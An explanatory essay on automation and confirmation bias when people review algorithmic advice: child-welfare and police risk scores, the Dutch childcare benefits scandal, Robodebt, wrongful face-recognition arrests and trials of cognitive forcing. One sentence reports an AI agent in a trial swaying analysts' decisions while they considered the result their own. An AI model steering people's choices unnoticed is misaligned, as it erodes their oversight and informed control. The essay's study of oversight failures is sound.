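The force in the last row needs more overrides, while the one in the middle row would have done better with none. Telling them apart requires knowing which scores were wrong, and selective outcomes make this difficult, as they do with judges. If police protect a woman and her partner does not attack her, the score may have been too high, or the protection may have worked.

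Officers may accept many wrong scores without believing them. Like judges, they may fear blame for a decision that ends badly, which should mainly discourage them from lowering scores. Raising a score carries less personal risk, though it may use up scarce patrols. So if blame is the main reason for the low override rate, most of the remaining overrides should be upward. Officers who trust the system should be about equally reluctant to change scores in either direction, if the system's errors go both ways. An overall acceptance rate of 95% does not show how many overrides went in each direction.

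Rules can discourage overrides too. Pennsylvania supervisors must write down a reason if they disagree with a mandatory flag, but not if they agree with it. Researchers could estimate the flag's effect by comparing families just below the threshold of 18 with families just above it. The two groups have almost the same predicted risk, so a jump in investigations at 18 would suggest that the flag itself affects decisions. The comparison would not show whether workers were avoiding paperwork or took the flag as a warning.

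Officials may also use their own judgment before the score appears. The officer who decides whether to accept a VioGén score has usually answered the questions it is based on. If she thinks a woman is in serious danger, she can answer doubtful questions in ways that raise the score, then accept it. The records will show agreement, even though her own judgment produced the result. Clerks and prison staff who enter the answers for other systems can influence scores in a similar way.

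### What staff say about their own decisions

Interviews can reveal reasons that override records leave out. Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed 13 Allegheny workers and supervisors in 2021. Several said that the tool gave families high scores for using many public services, and gave low scores to families who could pay for private ones. They also disregarded the tool when they knew something specific about the case. One family received the maximum score of 20, but the child was already in custody, so the worker saw no point in investigating the home.

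*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) identified four influences on how far Allegheny staff relied on the tool: what they knew about the case beyond the tool's data, how they rated its abilities against their own, the pressures and incentives within their organisation, and whether they thought it predicted the right thing. Only the second concerns trust in the tool's ability. A worker could think the tool was poor and still follow it because of organisational pressure, or think it was accurate and override it because it predicts foster care placement two years ahead, which has little to do with a child's immediate safety.

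Snow (2021) also found that deference was rare among the officials interviewed, which is useful evidence that officials do not see themselves as following a computer's orders. But people can report only the influences they notice. In Anthropic's trial, most analysts considered the final recommendation their own, although the agent had swayed many of the decisions behind it. Interviews are therefore more useful for detecting fear of blame or pressure from managers, which people usually know about, than for ruling out automation bias.

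#### Recruiters and generative AI

Surati and colleagues found a similar gap between perceived and actual control when they interviewed 22 American recruiters in late 2025. The recruiters generally said that they had the final word and that AI did only minor tasks or made no decisions. But they also used AI to define the qualifications for a job, write the criteria for judging interviews and summarise what candidates had said. Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" because it shapes the information recruiters use to make decisions.

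An override record would miss a chatbot's influence on the criteria a recruiter uses. Suppose a chatbot drafts a job advertisement that asks for five years' experience, and the recruiter leaves the figure in. A month later she applies that requirement and rejects a good applicant with four years' experience. The chatbot never recommended accepting or rejecting the applicant, so there was no recommendation for her to override.

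Many of the recruiters had not freely chosen to use AI. Senior managers had told some to use it, while others felt they needed it to keep up with their workload or with applicants who were using AI. This pressure differs from pressure to accept a particular recommendation, because a recruiter may be free to reject anything the software produces and still have no time to do the work without it. The recruiters nevertheless reported only small gains in efficiency.

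The study cannot show how common these experiences are. The researchers contacted 560 people through LinkedIn, seeking only those who had used generative AI in hiring, and interviewed 19. They relied on what recruiters remembered and were willing to disclose, and three participants withheld details because of company policy.

The interviews also suggest that recruiters, especially those early in their careers, may be losing the skills they need to check the software. The Allegheny workers who acted correctly despite wrong scores had learned to screen reports before the tool existed. A junior recruiter who has always had AI summaries may never have learned to judge an interview without one, which would make it harder to notice what a summary leaves out.

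## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Override records and interviews mostly come from offices that are running normally, but after a serious failure, investigators can demand internal documents and question leaders under oath. Investigators did so in the Netherlands after the tax office wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered them to repay the money. According to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024), many parents were financially ruined and hundreds of children were removed from their homes as a result. The government resigned in January 2021.

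The official reports describe two routes by which parents came under suspicion, and only one began with a risk score, although the case is a familiar example of officials trusting a biased algorithm.

### What the risk model did

About 583,000 households receive the benefit, which covers part of their childcare costs. The tax office pays it in advance, based on parents' estimates, and settles the amount later. In 2013 it began using a risk model to choose which claims to check before payment. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, examined the model in *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, published in July 2020.

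The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect claims. It compared each new claim with these examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare provider, and gave the claim a score from 0 to 1. Each month, the 100 claims with the highest scores went to officials for manual review.

One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Not having it raised the score, though not by enough to produce a high score on its own. The tax office said it had used this indicator since 2013, but the authority could confirm its use only from March 2016 to October 2018, because nobody had documented the model's earlier training. The tax office dropped the indicator when retraining showed that it no longer helped predict errors.

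Nationality can affect the right to benefits, since foreign parents must be living in the country lawfully. But the model did not check whether they had a residence permit, or the municipal registration that EU citizens need. It therefore rated a Polish mother who met every condition as riskier than a Dutch mother with the same claim. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found this unlawful and discriminatory, but did not find enough evidence to call it racial discrimination. Amnesty International called it racial profiling in its 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*.

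The risk model counted a Dutch parent with a second nationality as Dutch. News reports often give a different account of how the tax office used nationality. Associated Press (2020), for example, reported that the office had targeted people for investigation because they held two nationalities. Second nationalities did appear in separate fraud searches, and the tax office still had some on file in 2020, although it had told the authority in 2017 that it held no such data.

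### What the official saw

The official who reviewed a high-scoring claim knew that the model had selected it, but not why. She could check the details, phone the parent or ask for documents, which could delay payment. If she was satisfied, the tax office paid the benefit, including any arrears.

Without the reasons, she could not tell whether the score reflected something she had missed or mainly the applicant's nationality. She might also misunderstand the score. It estimated the risk that a claim was incorrect, and many incorrect claims are honest mistakes. Even the government once told parliament that the model indicated the likelihood of fraud, and later apologised for the error.

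### Tips about organised fraud

The other route began with tips from the police, municipal health services and other parts of the tax office. In 2013 the tax office set up a team, known as CAF, to catch people who organised benefit fraud, and many of its investigations concerned childcare agencies. Staff looked up the parents connected to a tip, including their nationalities, because they thought a group with a shared background could point to organised abuse.

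Some searches covered far more people than the tips that prompted them. In January 2014, staff learned of false deductions in 120 to 150 tax returns, sent from an internet address linked to a Ghanaian organisation in Amsterdam. They searched for every benefit claimant with Ghanaian nationality and found 6,047 who had applied for childcare benefit. In their own summary, they reported no clear link between nationality and abuse. A month later, after two identity numbers from an old fraud case became active again, they searched for all Bulgarians who had recently applied for childcare benefit.

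The tax office says risk scores did not determine which cases the fraud team investigated. But staff sometimes looked up the scores afterwards to see whether a tip involved many high-risk claims.

### How a missing signature became a debt

In several fraud cases, the tax office stopped the benefits of whole groups of parents before examining them individually. Parents then had to prove that they were entitled to the money. According to the Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), they needed evidence of the hours of childcare used and bank statements showing that they had paid their share of the cost. The tax office could demand repayments going back five years.

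*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), a report by a committee of the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2020), describes an "all or nothing" approach in which the tax office could reclaim the benefit for the entire year if a signature was missing or a parent had not paid her full share. Parents had usually already spent the money on childcare. The largest debts generally fell on the poorest families, because they received the largest benefits.

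Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year, the benefit covers €10,000 and the mother should pay the remaining €2,000, but she pays only €1,500. She would have to repay about €417 if the benefit were reduced in proportion to the costs actually paid, but under the all-or-nothing approach she has to repay the full €10,000.

She could ask for an affordable repayment plan. But the tax office refused such plans to people whose debts it blamed on intent or gross negligence, a label it applied to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. They had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments, so the mother in this example would owe €417 a month. If she fell behind, the tax office could seize her car or force the sale of her home.

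### Where bias could have entered

Automation bias could have affected the review of the 100 high-scoring claims. An official who could not see why a claim had scored highly might have assumed that something was wrong with it and kept asking for documents until she found a fault. The tax office could have tested for this by giving the same randomly chosen claims to two groups of reviewers and telling only one group that the model had selected them. If the group that was told this rejected more claims, the difference would have come from believing that the model had selected them.

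The evidence of confirmation bias is stronger. The fraud team's weekly reports show that staff thought parents were unlikely to be acting in good faith. Senior officials assumed that about 80% of the parents in a suspect group were in the wrong, but had no figures to support this. Anyone with that expectation could easily see a missing document as proof of fraud.

Faulty paperwork was weak evidence of fraud. A government plan from late 2013 noted that most childminding agencies and parents had something wrong in their contracts or timesheets. Suppose 90% of fraudsters and 60% of honest parents have such a fault. An official who is already 80% sure of fraud will be 86% sure after finding one, so almost all of her certainty comes from her initial assumption. If only 5% of the parents are fraudsters, the correct probability is about 7%.

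Stereotypes held by the staff and reflected in the model could have made this worse. An official who distrusted a group because it was Bulgarian could look up the parents' scores and find them high, partly because the parents were not Dutch. She would then count nationality twice, as the caseworker did with a change of address that was already in the score. If the examples of incorrect claims used to train the model came from checks that had focused on foreign parents, they would also have reflected the officials' suspicions.

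It is uncertain whether this happened. The authority read the minutes, from March 2018 to April 2019, of the meetings where staff chose the next steps in fraud cases, and found no sign that nationality had influenced those choices. But the minutes begin four years after the Ghanaian and Bulgarian searches.

### Strict rules and political pressure

Much of the harm would probably have occurred even if officials had not deferred to a score. The tax office's all-or-nothing approach predates the model. In 2009 the office asked the state's lawyer whether it could reclaim the whole benefit from parents who had not paid their own share. He advised it to assess each case individually and saw room for proportionate awards, but thought a strict reading of the law, requiring full recovery, could also be argued. The tax office chose the strict reading, and the country's highest administrative court upheld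 a full recovery in December 2012. The court did not change its position until October 2019.

Political pressure increased in 2013, when the press reported that a Bulgarian gang had used false addresses to collect housing and healthcare benefits. The tax office received €25 million a year for extra checks, but had to offset that sum by reducing wrongful payments. This target gives managers a reason to welcome every fault that officials find in a claim, whether or not anyone trusts the model.

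The number of people affected also suggests that the model was not the main cause. If the model sent officials 100 claims a month from 2013 to 2019, they received 8,400 in total. Even if all of these had led to a finding of intent or gross negligence, at least two-thirds of the people with that label must have received it some other way. The tax office also applied the label to other benefits, but used it mainly for childcare.

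Later investigations also put most of the blame on rules and institutions. The Adviescommissie uitvoering toeslagen, an advisory committee led by the former minister Piet Hein Donner, studied the CAF 11 case, in which the tax office stopped the benefits of parents who used one childminding agency. In *Omzien in verwondering 2*, the committee says that the parents suffered more from the "institutionally biased" way officials then assessed their claims than from the stopped payments. The Tweede Kamer also held a wider parliamentary inquiry. The first conclusion of its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), is that wrong choices in designing, introducing, applying and amending the law laid the basis for much of the misery.

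The strict rules explain why a mistake cost parents so much, but not how officials chose whose mistakes to look for. The rules also made any bias in that choice far more harmful. Suppose a biased selection method doubles a foreign parent's chance of a check from 1% to 2%. For the mother who underpaid by €500, this would raise the expected cost from about €4 to €8 under proportionate recovery, and from €100 to €200 under all-or-nothing recovery.

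Political pressure is also compatible with confirmation bias, since it may have convinced staff that most of the parents were frauds. As a rival explanation, it mainly weakens the case for automation bias.

### What an inquiry can show about individual judgment

Inquiries are good at establishing what the rules were, when they changed and what ministers knew. The documents leave little doubt that nationality raised risk scores, that reviewers could not see the reasons for a score, and that the tax office demanded full repayment for small faults. They do not show why individual officials rejected particular claims.

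The parliamentary committee's task in 2020 was to investigate ministers and senior officials. The role of junior staff was outside its remit, as were risk profiles and blacklists, so its report cannot show whether junior staff deferred to the risk scores or resisted them. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, relied largely on that report and said it could not establish causal links.

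In 2013, a tax official requested monthly counts of applicants by nationality, but later deleted the searches. The authority could not determine whether the searches had run every month or what the official had done with the results.

When the government reviewed a sample of the findings of intent or gross negligence, it judged 94% of them unjustified by current standards. These included cases where officials had not properly recorded their reasons or explained them to the parents, so the figure does not mean that 94% of the parents had made only honest mistakes. It is also weak evidence of what officials were thinking, because they could have failed to record their reasons whether they trusted a score, distrusted foreigners or were in a hurry.

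Some officials may have made no individual judgment. A February 2016 memo proposed applying the label, without any check, to everyone who owed more than €3,000, in order to clear 7,000 requests for repayment plans quickly. When the committee finished its report, it was still unclear whether the tax office had followed the proposal.

### Robodebt and MiDAS

In the Dutch case, officials were supposed to check claims but often checked them poorly. In two other benefit scandals, officials were largely removed from the decision.

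Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, took welfare recipients' annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. If someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then lost her job, the calculation put her income at A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing and rightly claimed benefits. She then had to disprove the resulting debt. Before the scheme, staff had usually investigated such discrepancies themselves. A royal commission condemned Robodebt in 2023.

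Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS, which from 2013 to 2015 could issue fraud findings without any official reviewing the case. It sent claimants questionnaires and could treat a missing reply as grounds for a fraud finding. When the state later reviewed about 22,000 of these automated findings, it reversed 93%.

Neither scandal is good evidence of automation bias, because no one reviewed the decisions the software made alone, so no one could have deferred to it. Training staff to question the software would not have helped with those decisions, but requiring someone to look at each case might have. In the Netherlands, an extra reviewer would have achieved little while the rules still required full repayment for a missing signature. But the Dutch tax office also stopped the benefits of whole groups without individual checks, and officials themselves chose to skip those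 checks.

### Compensation and later findings

In March 2017, a senior legal adviser at the tax office recommended compensating the CAF 11 parents, and the national ombudsman did the same that August. The government began compensating them only after journalists and members of parliament pressed it for answers. By 24 December 2019, 280 of the 287 parents in that case had received compensation. A year later, the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent the tax office had wronged. It also extended compensation to people wrongly treated over other benefits.

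The data protection authority fined the finance ministry €2.75 million in November 2021. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) lists keeping Dutch citizens' second nationalities on file as one of the violations. DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022) reports a further fine of €3.7 million in April 2022 over a list of suspected fraudsters that included some of the childcare benefit parents.

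After their experiment with civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggested that the scandal may have made Dutch officials more careful. However, the 2024 inquiry warned that the same thing could happen again unless officials fundamentally change how they regard people's constitutional rights, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

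## Wrongful arrests after face recognition matches

The Dutch inquiries could not show why individual officials rejected particular claims. Lawsuits over wrongful arrests can provide more evidence about individual judgment, because lawyers can ask the people who handled a case what they looked at and what they skipped. Several American lawsuits concern people whom police arrested after face recognition software suggested them as suspects.

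### How a police search works

Police start a face recognition search with a probe image, a picture of an unknown person, often from a security camera. The software compares the face with photographs in a database and lists the most similar ones. An analyst looks through the list and may choose one person as an investigative lead. A detective should then look for evidence that doesn't depend on the resemblance, such as phone records or DNA.

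Jennifer Coulson, an image examiner with the Michigan State Police, described under oath how the state runs face recognition searches (*Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson*, American Civil Liberties Union, 2023). Two algorithms search the state's driving licence photos and mugshots, and each returns either 243 photos or none, with the most similar first. Coulson typically examines about the first 25 if the probe image is clear and up to 150 if it is poor. She said she ignores the similarity score below each photo, but the order of the list still determines which faces she examines.

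At most one person on a list of 243 faces can be the person in the probe image. The software can return a full list even if the database has no photo of the culprit.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018, a man stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. Security cameras filmed him from above in poor light, with a baseball cap shading his face. Five months later, a detective requested a face recognition search using a still from the video.

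Robert Williams, a Black man from a Detroit suburb, was ninth on one algorithm's list and did not appear on the other's. A search of the FBI's database returned nothing. Coulson compared facial features one by one, including the shape of the nostrils and the thickness of the cheeks, and chose Williams as the lead. When a lawyer asked what she had done with the fact that the second algorithm had not listed him, she answered, "Nothing." A colleague reviewed her choice but received only the finished report, which did not show that the algorithms had disagreed.

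The photo on the list came from an expired licence. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which gives Williams's side of the case, says the state also had a newer photo of him, which did not come up as a likely match. Both absences were weak evidence that Williams was not the thief, since software can easily miss the right person when the probe image is this poor.

The report warned in capital letters that it was not a positive identification and did not justify an arrest. Detective Donald Bussa, who took over the case in May 2019, put Williams's current licence photo in a line-up with photos of five other people. A salesperson had spoken to the thief face to face, but Bussa could not get the store's employees to take part, so he turned to a security contractor who had seen the thief only on video. Another detective had told her about the match. She compared the photos with a still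 from the video that she had brought with her, and chose Williams.

Bussa requested an arrest warrant that day. He wrote that the search had produced a "hit" and that the contractor had identified Williams, but he did not mention that she had never seen the thief in person. He had not checked where Williams was at the time of the theft. According to the complaint, Williams was driving home from work outside Detroit. Police also had a licence plate from other thefts that Bussa attributed to the same man, but nothing connected it to Williams.

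Officers arrested Williams in January 2020 in front of his wife and two young daughters, and he spent about 30 hours in jail. By then the department had banned face recognition searches for non-violent thefts, but it did not apply the new policy to leads it already had. Prosecutors dropped the charge two weeks after the arrest.

The account of Bussa's investigation comes mainly from the complaint, but the police chief at the time called the investigation "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work". Detroit settled without admitting liability. White (2024) reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* that the city agreed to pay $300,000 and change its rules.

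The agreement attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) requires police to have independent, reliable evidence against a person before holding a line-up based on a match. A match and a line-up together can't justify a warrant. The department must also audit its cases back to 2017, and the court can enforce the agreement until June 2028.

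Another rule bars police from using the matched photo in a line-up. That would not have protected Williams, because Bussa used a different photo of him, but the requirement for other evidence would have, since the police had none.

### Why a line-up cannot confirm a lookalike

The contractor had seen only the video from which the probe image came, and she made her identification after hearing the software's result. She was repeating the software's comparison, although her identification looked like a second piece of evidence.

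A genuine eyewitness may not help much either. In The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025), an investigation based on police files, the psychologist Gary Wells says that police may effectively trick a witness by putting a suspect found through face recognition in a line-up. The software may have picked someone so similar to the culprit that many people could not tell them apart. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) calls this "a rigged lineup".

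In a hypothetical case, a detective thinks there is a 30% chance that a face recognition match is right, and the witness would pick the real culprit from a line-up 60% of the time. If an innocent suspect looked no more like the culprit than the other people in the line-up did, the witness might pick him 10% of the time, and being picked would raise the probability that the suspect is guilty to 72%. But if the witness would pick an innocent lookalike 50% of the time, the probability of guilt rises only to 34%. A detective who still believes 72% has counted the resemblance twice, as the caseworker did with the change of address.

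Checking an alibi is a much better test than a line-up, because an innocent person has a good chance of passing it and a guilty one does not. In a line-up, the witness is likely to pick the suspect whether or not the suspect is guilty. Detectives who hold a line-up but don't check the alibi resemble Wason's students, who tried only sets of numbers that fitted their guess. The detectives may weigh their evidence fairly and still go wrong, because they never looked for anything that could contradict the match.

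Police first suspect someone because of the software's match, then try to confirm that suspicion. The files show which checks police skipped but rarely why. Possible reasons include trust in the software, pressure to close cases and poor training. According to the complaint, Bussa had never received any training as a detective.

### Other wrongful arrests

In Christopher Gatlin's case, police pressed a witness towards the match. In 2020, two men beat a security guard on a train platform near St. Louis. A detective searched a mugshot database with an image of an attacker whose face was partly hidden by a hood and a surgical mask. The software suggested several people, including Gatlin. The guard had a brain injury and said he remembered very little. Body-camera footage shows him first pointing to another man's photo. The detectives did not accept this answer, and one encouraged him to imagine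 the men in a stocking cap until he chose Gatlin.

The victim's statement was the only evidence when police filed the complaint. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. Prosecutors dropped the charges in March 2024, after a judge watched the footage and excluded the identification. When asked in court, the lead detective said these steps were not a reliable way to identify a suspect.

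Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. Yu and Wessler, ACLU lawyers who described her case in 2026, say that a bank investigator sent a suspect's picture to an email list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran a search and replied with her name. The bank investigator passed it to one county's police as a face recognition result. Police in two other counties heard only that somebody had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's investigation, which made one search by an unknown person look like corroboration from another police force.

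Police have made the same kind of mistake since her arrest in 2021. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man they were looking for. Three months later, US Marshals in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps on a warrant from Fargo, North Dakota. According to Yu and Wessler, the Fargo police do not appear to have investigated whether she could have been there at the time of the crime.

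In another case, a correct match led to a wrongful arrest. Miami police arrested Jason Vernau in July 2024 for cashing a fraudulent $36,000 cheque after the software correctly identified him in a picture from the bank. But the bank had sent the wrong clip, and Vernau had been cashing a legitimate $1,500 cheque that day. Police did not check the time of the transaction or his bank accounts. A more accurate algorithm could not have prevented the arrest, because police treated the fact that Vernau was in the picture as proof that he had committed the crime.

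### Experiments on lists and labels

Experiments with fingerprints suggest that the order in which a system lists possible matches can mislead even experts. In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim changed the order of the prints in thousands of lists from an automated fingerprint system, then gave the lists to 23 examiners. The examiners spent more time on the print at the top and were more likely to declare it a match, whether or not it was. Inexperience or indifference cannot easily explain the result, because the examiners were doing their normal casework.

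A detective usually sees one face that somebody has already called a possible match. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested the effect of such a label on 376 volunteers. The volunteers judged whether pairs of photos showed the same person, on a seven-point scale from absolutely certain they did to absolutely certain they did not. Some also saw a label with each pair, "same" or "different", presented as the judgment of a computer or a human. Each pair carried the label "same" for half of these volunteers and "different" for the rest.

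The labels moved judgments by a full step on the scale, for example from "not sure" to "somewhat certain" that the faces belonged to the same person. Labels from a computer and a human had the same effect, although the volunteers trusted human identification less, so they showed no automation bias by the source test. A detective might be swayed as much by a colleague's tip as by a face recognition match.

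Howard and colleagues also found that the volunteers could tell matching and non-matching pairs apart equally well with and without labels. The labels changed how much resemblance the volunteers required before calling two faces the same. This is evidence against the idea that people neglect the faces once they have an answer, and suggests that telling reviewers to look more carefully would not remove the effect.

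Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), from the same research group, found in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* that an algorithm's answer influenced people more when the faces were masked. That is troubling for cases like Gatlin's, since police often turn to the software because a face is hard to see.

In a Towson University experiment, *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), 149 online participants compared a picture of a robber with three similar-looking people, presumably all innocent. The experiment randomly assigned the three people confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the resemblance to the robber at 4.21 on average for the person with the highest score, 3.58 for the middle one and 3.20 for the lowest. They could answer that none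 of the three was the robber, but 74% picked one of them.

In a second task, the researchers replaced the scores with random biographical details. Participants were most likely to pick the person said to have convictions for similar crimes. Investigators searching a mugshot database are in a similar position, since everyone in it has an arrest record. But the participants were members of the public, and most did badly when tested on their memory of the information about the suspects, so the effects may differ in size for trained analysts.

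#### Reviewers differ in ability

Training and experience do not guarantee accuracy. The Towson study cites research in which professional face examiners made errors in about 30% of simulated searches, even with better images than police usually have. Accuracy varied widely among examiners.

Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues gave nearly 4,000 people a standard face recognition test and compared their similarity judgments with those of six algorithms (*The influence of face recognition ability and race*, 2026). People who did well on the test agreed with the algorithms most. Dobolyi says in CU Boulder Today that an average person may be no better than a given model, and that reviewers' ability needs to be measured just as a model's does (*Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?*, 2026).

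A police force could therefore improve its reviews by testing its analysts and choosing the best. But the study measured agreement about which faces look similar, not how well reviewers reject false matches. If skilled reviewers and the software rate the same faces as similar, both may wrongly match some lookalikes.

### Error rates by race

The most widely cited figures on race come from 2019 tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. In the most extreme result, some of the software was up to 100 times as likely to misidentify Asian and Black people as white men. Williams said in his complaint that the company whose software listed him had submitted two algorithms, and that both misidentified Black people far more often than white people.

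NIST used good photographs, so its figures do not show how large the gap is with blurred stills from security cameras, and the software it tested is now seven years old. Dobolyi and colleagues found in 2026 that agreement between people and algorithms sometimes differed between Black and white faces, but that the difference varied by system. The study measured agreement rather than accuracy, so it does not replace the 2019 error rates. It suggests that a single figure for "face recognition" would be misleading, and that a police force needs results for the system it uses, on images like its own.

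A mugshot database can create a racial disparity in false matches even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. Fortune (2025) cites an ACLU study that found Black people are more likely to be in these databases because police arrest them more often for minor crimes. Suppose 20% of a city's Black residents and 5% of its white residents are in the database, and each innocent person in it is equally likely to come up as a false match. A Black resident is then four times as likely to be falsely matched as a white one. If the software is also twice as likely to falsely match a Black person in the database as a white person in it, the ratio rises to eight.

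Seven of the eight people in The Washington Post's review were Black, and the eighth, Vernau, was white. This could reflect biased software, a biased database, or police searching more often for Black suspects. Eight cases are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Bias in a mugshot database can't explain the Detroit case, because Williams's photo came from a driving licence.

### Why nobody knows the rate of wrongful arrests

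The Washington Post identified 75 police departments that used face recognition. Forty shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests, and 23 of those had records detailed enough to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of the 23 departments had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own rules. In one report, police called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

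The figure counts departments that made an arrest without independent evidence, so a department that did this once counts the same as one that does it every week. The departments that withheld records may do it more or less often than those that shared them. An arrest without independent evidence can also be of the right person. Police in Florence, Kentucky, made four such arrests, and one of the four people pleaded guilty.

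Yu and Wessler list 14 wrongful arrests, not including Vernau's, so the known total is at least 15. To turn this into a rate, researchers would need to know how many people police arrest after a match and how many wrongful arrests never become public. For example, if police had arrested 10,000 people after matches, 15 wrongful arrests would be a rate of 0.15%, but the true rate would be 3% if only one wrongful arrest in 20 became public.

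Both numbers are unknown. When The Washington Post published its review, only seven states had laws explicitly requiring disclosure of face recognition searches. An earlier Post investigation of more than 1,000 criminal cases found that authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the software, according to a summary in the trade publication Biometric Update. Defendants who don't know about a search cannot challenge it, and an innocent person who accepts a plea bargain may never appear on any list of wrongful arrests.

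The known cases don't show whether wrongful arrests are becoming more common. Yu and Wessler write that they have increased, but the dates they give show two or three a year from 2021 to 2025. More cases from the later years may still emerge, since Kimberlee Williams's case took almost five years to become widely known.

### The case for the technology

Police credit face recognition with helping to solve difficult cases, including the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Federal investigators in that case used the software to find people worth investigating, in line with police policies. They also collected phone locations and social media posts, and the investigation led to more than 1,200 convictions.

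Supporters of police face recognition can also point out that people are poor at recognising strangers. Howard and colleagues cite error rates above 10% when people compare unfamiliar faces. The National Registry of Exonerations lists 986 cases since 1989 that involved a mistaken witness, more than a quarter of its total, and witnesses made such mistakes long before police had this software. A ban would leave police relying more on witnesses and on officers' own ability to match faces.

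Biometric Update reported on a 2018 study by NIST and three universities in which trained face examiners working with an algorithm were more accurate than either two examiners together or the best algorithms alone. But many of the police officers who decide whether a match looks right are not specialists.

Responding to The Washington Post's review, Biometric Update argued that lax police work is a problem alongside automation bias. Better police work would have prevented most of the known arrests. Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks in 2019 although DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to somebody else. Detroit police arrested Michael Oliver that year although his arms were covered in tattoos and the suspect's were not.

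However, the match that starts an investigation also affects its quality. The experiments suggest that a match makes two faces look more alike to the officer checking it. The software also picks out innocent people who closely resemble the culprit and may have no other connection to the crime, and ordinary police work rarely produces such suspects. Witnesses are least able to clear someone who looks like the culprit, so police need stronger evidence from other sources than they would for a suspect found another way.

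## Trials of ways to reduce over-reliance

Detroit police may no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a face recognition match and a line-up. Most remedies for over-reliance are milder. They leave the decision to reviewers but encourage them to think harder, tell them more about the advice, or give them a stronger reason to check it.

A remedy for automation bias can leave confirmation bias unchanged or make it worse. For example, if a caseworker who distrusts foreign-born claimants has to write down her judgment before she sees a fraud score, she then has a written opinion to defend.

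### Making people think before they accept advice

In the best-known trial of cognitive forcing, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly in 75% of the meals. Some participants had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it. The comparison groups either saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately or had no AI.

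| | No AI | AI without forcing | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points, but when the AI was wrong, people in the forcing group still did much worse than people working without AI.

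Forcing also did not improve accuracy across all the meals, which implies that it made people reject more good advice. The figures in the table suggest that when the AI was correct, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time without forcing and 67% with it. If these effects held at other error rates, forcing would raise overall accuracy only when the AI was wrong in more than about one case in five. An agency might still accept lower overall accuracy to prevent wrongful sanctions, since stopping an honest claimant's benefit can do more harm than missing an overpayment.

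Participants found the forcing designs more complex. They also tended to do worse on cases the AI got wrong when they used the designs they liked and trusted more. An office that chooses software by staff satisfaction may therefore end up with a design that does less to reduce over-reliance.

Buçinca and colleagues report that cognitive forcing mainly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of these people who chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement from 2% to 11%. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient alone, so the evidence of unequal benefits is weak.

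#### A heart-sound aid that became unreliable

The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly in the meal experiment, so its results don't particularly support judging first. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a randomised trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, tested that method on doctors. Schlicker and colleagues gave 48 physicians an AI that helped classify heart sounds, and lowered its reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

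*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) reports that the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. The AI was always wrong in the last block, so they must have rejected its advice more than half of the time, but not reliably. Only six of the 48 physicians said without prompting that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

In a trial described in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026), one group of physicians recorded their own judgment before they saw the AI's answer. This did not improve their overall accuracy. In the last block they scored 52%, compared with 65% for the physicians who saw the AI's answer first.

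The trial had so few physicians that the difference in the last block could be due to chance, and a modest benefit could have gone undetected. The results are a good reason to stop treating judging first as a proven safeguard, but weak evidence that it does harm. The setting was also unusual, because the researchers deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues in the last block, 38% of the participants were still in training, and real systems rarely fail so abruptly.

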